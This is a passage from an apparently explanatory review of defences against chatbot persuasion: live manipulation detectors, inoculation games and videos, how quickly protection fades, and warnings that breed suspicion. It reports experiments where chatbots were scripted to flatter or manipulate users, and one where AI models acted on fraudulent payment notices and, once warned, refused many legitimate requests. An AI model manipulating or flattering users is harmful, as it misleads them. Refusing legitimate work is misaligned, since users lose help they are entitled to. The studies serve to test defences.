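People followed the chatbot most often when it flattered them, in 77 percent of cases, and they flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages. The trial was too small to show whether alerts helped against flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner about sycophancy that stayed on screen throughout, and it had no clear effect on people's judgements of their own conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the banner didn't change.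 An alert about a specific compliment might do better, but it would also leave that feeling in place.

### When the detector is wrong

The Watchdog's detector matched the planted patterns 92 percent of the time when the researchers were choosing among nine models, but only about 80 percent of the time in the experiment. Most of its errors were false alarms. On average, people with dismissable alerts got 8.7 correct alerts and 4.1 false ones, and the detector missed 1.3 patterns. A few of the alarms counted as false may have been right, since the chatbot could flatter people without being scripted to, but human judges found a dark pattern in only 2 percent of the replies that were meant to be neutral.

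False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, because manipulation would presumably be rarer. The detector caught 87 percent of planted patterns and raised an alarm on 23 percent of the other replies. If only one reply in 28 were manipulative, it would raise about seven alerts for every 28 replies, and about six of them would be false. Users would probably start ignoring the alerts, or reject good advice because of them.

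Missed patterns create the opposite risk, because users may take no warning from the watchdog to mean that an answer is fair. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would be better off leaving.

The Watchdog's task was also easier than detecting an accidental slant. The researchers told the chatbot to give one option several warm sentences and the other a single plain one, and told the detector to look for nearly the same pattern. An accidental slant may show only across many answers, but the detector assessed each exchange separately.

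### Whether live alerts are inoculation

Smith and colleagues describe DISARM as inoculation, but it doesn't fit the usual definition, which requires refuting arguments before people encounter them. DISARM's first alert appeared after three replies from a chatbot that was already manipulating people at full strength. The alerts explained the chatbot's tactics but didn't answer its arguments. If the chatbot called a risky investment a rare opportunity, the alert could point out the pressure, but the user still had to work out whether the investment was sound.

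The Watchdog's briefing is prebunking, and adding the writing exercise brings it close to active, technique-based inoculation. LLMimic is harder to classify because its players encounter and produce persuasive messages in a harmless setting, but the game does more to explain where such messages come from than to refute them.

Inoculated people should be able to resist persuasion on their own, but an alert might work only while it is on the screen. Researchers could test this by showing people alerts in one conversation but not in the next. If those people still resisted better than people who had never seen an alert, the alerts would have trained them. Neither DISARM nor the Watchdog has been tested this way.

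Training and alerts also fail for different reasons. Training takes time in advance, and people have to remember it and recognise when to use it, but few of the Watchdog's participants recognised anything. However, it works with any chatbot and needs no access to private conversations. Users need only a moment to attend to an alert, but they have to do so each time, and some system has to read everything they and the chatbot write.

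Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their watchdog as a second layer of persuasion. It changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and a company could use the same method to steer people towards its own products. The researchers want independent audits of such monitors, and versions that run on the user's own device. Their prototype sent conversations to a model they hosted, but they chose one with downloadable weights so that later versions could run locally.

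An alert for unintended influence would probably have to describe the answer instead of accusing the chatbot. If someone asks how a congestion charge affects people on low incomes and gets only drawbacks, the alert could mention the missing points about bus passengers and cheaper fares. This would supply part of a refutation, which DISARM's labels didn't do. But the monitor would need to identify what a balanced answer contains, and a model trained on much the same text as the chatbot might leave out the same things.

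## How long the protection lasts

Inoculation usually loses much of its effect within weeks unless people practise what they learned or get a booster (a later repeat meant to restore the effect). This evidence comes from texts, games and videos about misinformation. No trial of a defence against chatbots seems to have tested whether the protection lasted beyond the day people received it. Estimates for chatbots are therefore guesses based on other kinds of message, and they are even less certain when nobody intends the influence.

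### Why follow-up tests change the answer

Players of the online game Bad News learn six misinformation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiratorial reasoning, by spreading fake news to a simulated audience. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), the psychologist Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed players for months. Participants played either Bad News or Tetris and rated the reliability of headlines.

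The first experiment tested people at regular intervals for three months, and 118 of the 151 participants finished. Playing Bad News lowered average ratings of fake headlines by 0.53 points more than playing Tetris did, both immediately after the game and at the last test (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020, *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*).

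The second experiment left out the tests in between, and 110 of 194 people finished. The difference fell from 0.42 points to 0.15 over two months and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the regular tests had kept the protection from fading in the first experiment. A third experiment found that people weren't just memorising their answers to particular headlines.

The first two experiments had different participants, so comparing them can't settle the matter. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation directly. Some people judged social media posts straight after watching an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others judged them only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, people who had taken the earlier test were 0.42 standard deviations better than an untreated group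 at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, while those who hadn't were only 0.01 better. A second study, which used a game instead of a video, found much the same.

The 0.42 figure has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result is a problem for any study that tests the same people on the day of the intervention and again later, because the first test is a kind of booster, and few people who see a prebunking video online will take a test afterwards.

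### Texts, games and videos over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, made up of five studies with 11,759 people in total. One study tested a text about climate change, one tested Bad News, and three tested a short video on emotionally manipulative language.

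In the text study, people estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming (the correct answer is 97 percent). They then read about a misleading petition that suggested scientists disagree. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80 percent among people who had not read an inoculation. People who had read one just beforehand raised their average estimate from 85 to 92 percent. The inoculation stated the scientific consensus as well as warning about the petition, so some of the effect came from learning a fact.

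The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who got no inoculation.

| Format | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
| Video, with a test on the first day | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

After a month, the text kept 38 percent of its initial effect and the video 78 percent. But everyone in that video study had taken a test on the first day. In the other video studies, the effect became indistinguishable from zero within two weeks without a booster. The claim in the paper's abstract that videos are effective for a month therefore applies to people who have had practice, such as the first-day test.

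The formats also differed in scope, since the text protected one belief against a direct attack, while players of the game had to recognise six techniques in headlines on many subjects. Maertens and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to remember a narrow lesson and to recognise when to use it. They also mention an earlier experiment in which both a text and a game taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster. A lesson's scope may therefore matter more than its format. This creates a trade-off for chatbot users, because the narrow lessons that seem to last longest are the least useful against new arguments.

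Many people also dropped out before the last test. The losses were 48 percent of those due to take it in the text study, 47 percent in the game study and 60 percent in the final video study. Drop-out rates differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups, which makes the comparisons fairer, but people who return for a survey a month later may remember lessons better than most. The game study ended with only about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so we can't tell whether the game's effect had disappeared or only become too small to detect.

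Even a month is short for a defence against belief drift. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to calling 30 days "long-term" and thought such small effects made the comparison with vaccines misleading. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds. They added a sentence to the paper saying psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off faster.

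### Fading memory or fading motivation

Researchers disagree about why protection fades. The traditional account is that the sense of threat wears off and people lose the motivation to defend their beliefs. Others favour a memory account, in which people forget what they learned.

The choice of booster depends on which account is right. If protection fades because people lose motivation, a booster only needs to remind them of the threat, ideally just before they meet a persuasive message. If it fades because they forget, the booster has to repeat the lesson or make them recall it, and it should come early, because forgetting is fastest soon after learning. In the congestion charge example, a motivational booster might remind people that chatbots can give one-sided answers, while a memory booster would remind them to ask which groups a list of drawbacks leaves out.

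Maertens and colleagues compared these approaches in their last video study. People watched a second video about nine days after the inoculation video, and the researchers tested them again 20 days later.

| Second video | Effect at 29 days (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to misinformation | 0.23 |
| Warning about the threat, without the lesson | 0.26 |
| Repeat of the original | 0.25 |
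| Reminder of the lesson, without the warning | 0.44 |

Only the reminder of the lesson clearly improved on a single inoculation. By a rough calculation, its advantage over the unrelated video was three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the five studies, people who remembered more of the lesson tended to resist misinformation better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did.

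Other results fit the memory account less well. Repeating the original video improved people's memory of it slightly more than the reminder did, but hardly improved their judgement of the posts. A five-minute booster version of Bad News also clearly improved players' memory, but they were not detectably better at judging fake headlines after 29 days. The text's effect at 29 days was 0.48 standard deviations with a repeat and 0.28 without, but the difference could be due to chance. Better memory of a lesson may be necessary for lasting protection but not sufficient.

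The test of the motivation account was also weak. The threat video didn't leave people any more motivated, so the study can't show what greater motivation would have done. The researchers measured motivation 20 days after the second video, when any increase could have faded. John Banas, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation and reviewed this paper, doubted that the threat video could have worked, because it gave people nothing to think about. Maertens and colleagues now propose a combined account, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory determines how long it protects them.

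Other research gives the memory account some support. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, found that people who forgot a correction were more likely to return to the false belief. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that a game improved people's ability to recognise misinformation by increasing their persuasion knowledge, not their sense of threat. More practice at the start evidently doesn't guarantee longer protection. The game ran over five days, but its benefit didn't last until the follow-up, whereas a brief lesson in the same project worked for at least seven days.

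McGuire proposed that protection against new arguments takes time to develop. Maertens and colleagues found the largest effects straight after the inoculation, but the text study used an attack that the inoculation had already covered. The game and the video used new examples, but they taught people to recognise techniques rather than to defend a belief.

Even people who remember a lesson well may get little protection from unintended influence, because a calm, slightly slanted summary doesn't prompt them to apply the lesson.

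### A trial of videos about antisemitism

PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026) seems at first to show a more durable effect. PERIL, an American lab that studies extremism, had an interest in the result because it tested videos from its own prebunking programme, which it ran with an organisation called Boundless. One of the paper's two studies followed 2,394 American adults for about four and a half weeks. The videos explained how people who deny or distort the Holocaust raise misleading questions to make settled facts seem doubtful. Participants then had to recognise this technique in a post on an unrelated subject.

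| Time of test | Watched a video | Did not watch | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 72% | 43% | 29 |
| About 2 weeks | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| About 4½ weeks | 75% | 63% | 12 |

The difference shrank because people who had never seen a video improved by 20 points, not because viewers got worse at recognising the technique. Those who hadn't watched may have learned from taking the test, or the less attentive among them may have dropped out. PERIL's brief gives no drop-out figures or margins of error, so we can't tell which. If they learned from the tests, viewers probably did too, as in Capewell and colleagues' studies. The 75 percent would then overstate how much someone remembers after seeing the video once on TikTok.

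After four and a half weeks, 57 percent of viewers couldn't recall the video, but this group still recognised the technique more often than non-viewers. PERIL concludes that the skill doesn't depend on remembering the video. This is consistent with the memory account, because people can remember a lesson after forgetting where they learned it, and Maertens and colleagues mainly tested memory of the lesson's content.

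Video length may also matter. Versions with an AI presenter taught the technique as well as those with a human presenter, but when the AI version was only about 20 seconds long, its effect faded more over time.

PERIL's other study shows why recognition is an incomplete measure of protection. A video about blaming all Jews for the actions of the Israeli government raised recognition of that technique from 66 to 87 percent. It also made the antisemitic claim seem slightly more credible, and a retest confirmed this. If a booster for that video worked only by strengthening people's memory of it, it could prolong the claim's added credibility as well as people's ability to recognise the technique.

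### What fading would mean for chatbot users

The trials of warnings, games and alerts against chatbot persuasion measured effects in the same session. A two-wave experiment on election rumours measured delayed effects, but in that experiment AI helped write the prebunks and wasn't the source of the persuasion. We therefore have to assume a rate of fading to estimate what it might mean for chatbot users.

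As a hypothetical example, suppose that a lesson at first reduces persuasion by 48 percent, the headline figure for Orchinik and Rand's warnings, and that its effect halves every two weeks. The reduction after *t* days is

p(t) = p0 × 2^(−t/h)

where p0 is the initial reduction and h is the half-life, the time it takes for the effect to halve. Eight weeks is four half-lives, so the reduction falls from 48 percent to 24, 12, 6 and finally 3 percent. A conversation that would move an unprotected person 10 points would move this person 5.2 points on the first day and 9.7 points after eight weeks.

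The result depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for chatbots. The table applies rough half-lives from Maertens and colleagues' 2025 studies to the same starting figure.

| Basis for the half-life | Half-life | Reduction in persuasion after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game, over 9 days | 5 days | Less than 0.1% |
| Assumed in the example | 14 days | 3% |
| Text, over 29 days | 21 days | 7% |
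| Video with a test on the first day, over 29 days | 81 days | 30% |

A constant half-life is also too simple, because forgetting slows down. The text lost almost half its effect in the first eight days, then about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. The formula may therefore underestimate how much protection remains after several months.

The effect of AI persuasion may outlast this protection. In one large experiment, more than a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month, whereas in the example only a quarter of the initial protection would remain after four weeks. A defence that works during a conversation still has a lasting benefit, because it prevents a shift that would have partly persisted. But fading leaves people less protected in later conversations, so it matters most for belief drift.

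Suppose the same person has eight weekly conversations, starting on the day of the lesson. The lesson would reduce persuasion by an average of 19 percent across the eight. If a booster every two weeks restored the full effect, the average reduction would be 41 percent. That would take three boosters in under two months, and the person would have to keep taking them for as long as they used the chatbot. In their reply to the reviewers, Maertens and colleagues predict that more than five boosters would make protection last for many months, but they gave participants only one in their studies.

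### A warning in every session

A warning at the start of each session would avoid the problem of forgetting, and it could also restore users' motivation when they need it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. A chatbot could show such a notice every day, but people in that experiment had only one conversation, so it couldn't show whether the effect would fade as they got used to the notice.

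Research on computer security suggests that people quickly become habituated to warnings, meaning they respond less after seeing them repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer. In a laboratory experiment, attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week and only partly recovered overnight. In a later three-week field experiment, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones, and they heeded the warnings much less by the end.

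Changing how a warning looked, for example by adding a symbol, turning the background red or making it jiggle, slowed the decline considerably. People who saw changing warnings still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 percent improvement in attention and compliance.

Changing only a warning's wording may not be enough. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 14 percent of people immediately noticed a change in the content of a message they had seen many times in quick succession. People could therefore miss a chatbot's new warning about a particular subject if it appeared in the same familiar box as all its other notices. Ebert and colleagues (2023) write in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* that habituation can also spread between systems.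 People who have learned to dismiss cookie notices may dismiss a chatbot's warning too.

These experiments measured whether people looked at warnings or followed them, not whether their beliefs changed. Someone who no longer looks at a warning may still know what it says and be a little more careful because of it. But *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may take a familiar warning that an answer could be wrong as a sign of honesty. If so, the warning could make them trust the answer more.

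One field study comes closer to unintended influence, because its participants used ordinary ChatGPT and Claude in everyday life. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users a browser extension that checked each reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. The extension recorded its results without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks, but how they used the chatbots did not clearly change.

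The extension flagged 44 percent of replies in the second week, or about five per person per day. At that rate, Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that users' attention could start to fall on the first day. The extension study couldn't properly test this, because the flags were visible for only a week and the researchers paid users a bonus of up to $40 for feedback on them. Two to three weeks later, Elangovan and colleagues asked users whether they were still more cautious and still checked more answers. Their answers can't show whether a chatbot would have changed their beliefs any less.

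Fewer warnings would leave more time for attention to recover. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much less when the warnings came at a quieter moment than when they interrupted a task. Limiting notices to contested subjects could help, as could varying their appearance. A notice could include a short reminder of a lesson, such as to ask what the answer leaves out, since a reminder was the most effective booster in the video study. Nobody has tested this combination. It would also depend on the chatbot recognising contested subjects, and an accidental slant may appear in answers that neither the user nor the developer thinks of as political.

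## Better judgement or more distrust

A defence can reduce persuasion by improving people's judgement or by making them believe less of everything. Researchers disagree about which effect misinformation games have, and few trials with chatbots have tested this. The difference matters especially for unintended influence, because ordinary chatbots are right more often than they are wrong, and people who distrust them miss out on a lot of true information.

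### How to tell discernment from suspicion

Discernment is the ability to tell true or sound messages from false or misleading ones. Someone can reject more false headlines by judging them better or by rejecting more headlines of every kind. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discernment from this general suspicion.

The theory assumes that every message seems true to a person to some degree. True messages seem truer on average, but some false ones seem truer than some true ones. The person accepts any message that seems truer than a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, measures discernment as the distance between how true the true and false messages seem on average, in standard deviations. The value c gives the position of the criterion, and is positive for a suspicious person and negative for a trusting one.

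If H is the share of true messages a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(40%) is −0.253.

Suppose that people accept 70 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones before some training, and 60 and 30 percent afterwards.

| | Before | After |
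|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted (H) | 70% | 60% |
| False headlines accepted (F) | 40% | 30% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Suspicion (c) | −0.14 | +0.14 |

The training has made people more suspicious and no more discerning. A study that tested only false headlines would report a 10-point improvement.

Comparing the drop in belief for true and false headlines doesn't fully separate better judgement from more distrust. Suppose people accept 95 percent of true headlines and 50 percent of false ones, then become more suspicious and accept 84 and 26 percent. The gap grows from 45 points to 58, which looks like better judgement, but d′ stays at about 1.64. Belief in the true headlines fell less only because people were so sure of them to begin with.

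Many studies ask people to rate headlines on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them. Researchers can then calculate H and F at each point on the scale and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on how many of the messages are true. The next table takes the change from the first example and applies it to 100 messages.

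| True messages out of 100 | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 68 |
| 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 80 | 68 | 62 |

Suspicion helps people who read mostly propaganda but hurts those who read mostly accurate information. Chatbot users are probably closer to the last row of the table, since even the models that Hackenburg and colleagues used to persuade people made mostly accurate claims. But the table weights all mistakes equally, and believing a false claim about a drug dose could do more harm than doubting several true ones.

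### What players of Bad News learn

Most early trials of Bad News, a game in which players spread fake news, compared average ratings of headlines before and after play. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and players became more inclined to call all headlines false.

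A 2020 trial by Basol and colleagues shows how the original researchers could have mistaken distrust for better judgement. People rated 18 false posts and three true ones, but the researchers left the true ones out of their published analysis. They found that the game lowered ratings of false posts, and concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham put the true posts back in, the area under the curve, which measures how well people tell true posts from false ones, rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for Bad News players and from 0.70 to 0.71 for Tetris players. Both changes could be due to chance, but the Bad News players had clearly become more suspicious.

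The first evaluation of the game, with about 14,000 players, showed a small gain in discernment. However, its two true headlines said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. People rated these 6.1 out of 7 for reliability before playing, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt what they had seen on the news for months. The researchers had made up the false headlines, such as one about a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, so belief in those could fall more easily.

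*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the results of most of the experiments on the game that researchers have analysed this way. Some appear below, along with a new experiment from the same paper. The figures are changes after playing, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Discernment | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation (2019) | About 14,000 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
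| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 198 | +0.09 (could be chance) | +0.47 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment | 118 | +0.12 (could be chance) | +1.40 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second experiment | 110 | +0.20 (could be chance) | +0.87 |
| Iyengar and colleagues (2023) | 1,002 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) | 150 | −0.04 (could be chance) | +0.10 (could be chance) |

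In the first experiment by Maertens and colleagues, the protection that lasted three months was a lower rating of fake headlines, so it may have been mostly suspicion. Tetris players in that experiment also became more suspicious, by 0.55 standard deviations, perhaps because rating so many false headlines put them on guard.

Iyengar and colleagues' Indian experiment is the exception, with a sizeable gain in discernment. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indians and swapped the order for half of them, and the gain disappeared. Their sample was large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one.

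*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of Basol and colleagues' trial, each run by a team of Canadian undergraduates and using more true posts than the original. There were 353 participants in all. Among people who played the game, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51. The data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had some effect.

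These results are stronger evidence that suspicion increased than that judgement failed to improve. Most discernment estimates are slightly positive, and trials with one or two hundred people and a handful of true headlines could easily miss a small benefit. The tests may also have encouraged suspicion, since false posts outnumbered true ones by three to one in Graham and colleagues' test and by six to one in Basol and colleagues' test.

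Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might not improve discernment. It teaches players about false news but very little about true news. Some of the techniques it covers, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. And people may judge headlines largely by intuition, which explicit rules do little to improve. The same problems could affect lessons about chatbots, since a user who has seen only slanted answers hasn't learned what a fair answer looks like.

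### The defenders' reply

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, the psychologists behind Bad News, responded partly by changing the game. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, acknowledged that players might become too sceptical of real news and added an exercise at the end of the game. Players rated true and false headlines, then learned whether they had been right and which manipulative technique, if any, each headline used.

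In two randomised experiments with 512 people, players who got feedback were better than those who didn't at identifying both true and false headlines a week later. Four more experiments used the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square, and found that the benefit came mainly from recognising real news. But the researchers couldn't randomise these players, so they compared people who had played at different times. In the three experiments that used Bad News, discernment improved by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible.

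*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis that addresses the question more directly. The team, which again included van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds the analysis rigorous and is more inclined to think that inoculation works, but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them doesn't correct it. People could become very good at spotting misinformation written by researchers without getting better at spotting what they encounter in everyday life.

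*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false, without improving discernment. Feedback had no clear effect, contrary to Leder and colleagues' results. Paying people to be accurate improved discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that people can judge better than they usually do when they have a reason to try, though chatbot users are unlikely to be paid for each correct judgement.

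The two analyses are of similar size, so the number of participants is no reason to prefer one over the other. Differences in the choice of experiments and test items probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of the evidence on both sides is compatible with a small average gain in discernment from inoculation. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to reconcile, and resolving it would take new trials run by independent teams with a wide range of true and false items.

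Lessons about a single subject have given more encouraging results. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three trials of a game called Bad Vaxx, with 2,326 people in total. Players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other posts, and the version in which they fought misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* describes an inoculation about accuracy that had a small benefit, improving judgements of false statements against climate action by about 0.11 standard deviations. It made no meaningful difference to judgements of false statements in favour of climate action. Nor did it meaningfully change judgements of true statements, so the benefit came without general suspicion.

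Inoculation isn't the only defence with this problem. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, collected new data and also found more scepticism. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare defences in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, and cite this result as evidence about fact-checks and media literacy tips, which aren't forms of inoculation. So although Stafford counts the result as independent evidence against inoculation, it is stronger evidence that talking about misinformation in general can make people sceptical. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Of these defences, that warning is the most similar to a general warning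 about AI.

### When true claims use the same techniques

Technique-based inoculation assumes that manipulative language is a sign of falsehood. In Nohlen (2026), *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change, some of which used one of seven persuasion techniques. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mostly with true statements.

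People evidently discount this kind of language without any training, and their agreement with true claims falls most. One reason may be that people already disagreed with many of the false claims, so their agreement had less room to fall. Training that makes people even warier of these techniques could make them reject more true claims. It could help people resist appeals to authority and the presentation of only two options, which raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones. Name-calling and stock phrases that shut down discussion lowered agreement with both, so people seem to need little help resisting them.

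A reminder about accuracy might limit the damage. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues found that teaching people about manipulation helped only when paired with a prompt to think about accuracy (*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*). Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both this paper and Simchon and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the dispute isn't simply between two separate groups of researchers.

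Guo and colleagues combined a lesson on persuasion techniques with a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. The lesson, or "playbook", came from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. About 65 percent of the claims appealed to authority and about the same share to emotion. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication often appeared together.

The study randomly assigned 749 Americans to five groups. One group got no briefing, and the others got an accuracy prompt, the playbook, the reminder, or the playbook with the reminder. Each person then rated on a seven-point scale how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

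| Claims | Change in the gap with the playbook and reminder (points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.23 (could be chance) |
| Unfamiliar | +0.42 (0.03 to 0.80) |
| Familiar | +0.04 (−0.43 to 0.50) |

Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. The chance of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 percent, and this measure doesn't have the problem with gaps described earlier. But the evidence for that rise is weak (p = .047), and people rated their familiarity with each claim only after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. The playbook also put some people off, with only 85 percent of those who got it finishing, compared with 92 percent of the others.

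The study is good evidence that a lesson on techniques needn't make people cynical, but only suggestive evidence that such a lesson improves judgement. The benefit for unfamiliar claims is promising because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

It is less clear that the playbook would help against unintended influence. GPT-4o wrote the false claims because the researchers asked for them, and an ordinary chatbot's slanted answer is unlikely to mention a conspiracy. The analysis of fact-checked claims shows how common a technique is in misinformation, but a technique is a useful clue only if it is less common in true claims, and a true medical claim may well appeal to authority too.

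### Testing defences against accurate chatbots

A defence that halves all persuasion also halves how much an accurate chatbot can correct people's beliefs. Suppose that nine out of ten conversations move a person 10 points towards the truth and the tenth moves them 10 points away from it. Such a defence would prevent 5 points of error and lose 45 points of learning. To break even, a defence that halves misleading persuasion could reduce accurate persuasion by only about 6 percent (5 / 90). Few of the trials can show whether a defence meets this demanding standard.

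| Trial | Did it compare accurate with misleading persuasion? |
|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand's warnings | No. Chatbots argued one side of political issues. |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure | No. The chatbot always argued for a policy. |
| DISARM | No. The chatbot always had a harmful aim. |
| AI Watchdog | No. Neutral replies served only to count false alarms. |
| LLMimic | Partly. One chatbot raised money for charity and another for no cause. |
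| Jones and colleagues' unreliable assistant | Yes, but everyone saw the same caution, so it didn't test a defence. |
| Guo and colleagues' playbook | Yes, but with single claims instead of conversations. |

We therefore can't tell from a large reduction in persuasion, such as DISARM's 78 percent, whether people became better at judging the chatbot's arguments or just ignored them. In LLMimic's trial, donations to a real charity fell about as much as payments for no cause, which looks more like general reluctance than better judgement, though the trial was too small to be sure.

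In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' study, students accepted 84 percent of correct answers and 57 percent of false ones. That gives a discernment score (d′) of 0.82 and a response bias (c) of −0.59, so they could tell true from false to some extent but were very trusting. If they kept the same discernment but became neither trusting nor suspicious, they would accept 66 percent of correct answers and 34 percent of false ones. With an assistant that was right half of the time, they would then judge 66 answers out of 100 correctly instead of 64. With one that was right 80 percent of the time, the number would fall from 76 to 66. High trust in a chatbot can therefore be sensible for someone who can't easily tell when it is wrong.

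*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on five AI models instead of people. The models received false notices and matching genuine ones, each asking for an action such as a payment. A forewarning cut the share of harmful requests that Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 89 to 48 percent. In signal detection terms, the model became more reluctant to act (c rose from −0.34 to +0.76) and no better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones (d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43, a drop that could be due to chance). Yet the same warning made the models' ratings of which notices were credible more accurate. People may not respond as models do, but the result is a reason to test what warned users do with good advice, as well as how they rate it.

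Signal detection is also hard to apply here, because it needs items that are definitely true or false, and most of the warning trials used political questions, which often have no correct answer. Accidental slant is even harder to assess this way, because every statement in a slanted answer may be true. Someone who correctly accepted them all would have perfect discernment by the usual measure and could still come away with a one-sided view.

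To test a warning against unintended influence, researchers could compare a balanced answer with one that leaves out half the relevant facts. In the congestion charge example, one group would read about both the drivers who lose and the bus passengers who gain, and another would read only about the drivers. Half of each group would first see a warning. A good warning would reduce the effect of the incomplete answer and still let people learn from the complete one. The experiment would need about four times as many people as a simple test of a warning to detect an effect of the same size, because it compares the warning's effect on one answer with its effect on the other.

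### Three ways a defence can backfire

People use "backfire" for several different problems, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

A defence can stop people from learning something true. Graham and colleagues' players believed true posts less, and Chun and colleagues' inoculation against fake experts made people slightly less likely to click on a reliable headline that cited Nobel laureates. Guo and colleagues found no such loss, so this effect isn't inevitable. There is very little evidence either way for conversations with chatbots, because hardly any of the trials included accurate persuasion that a defence could block.

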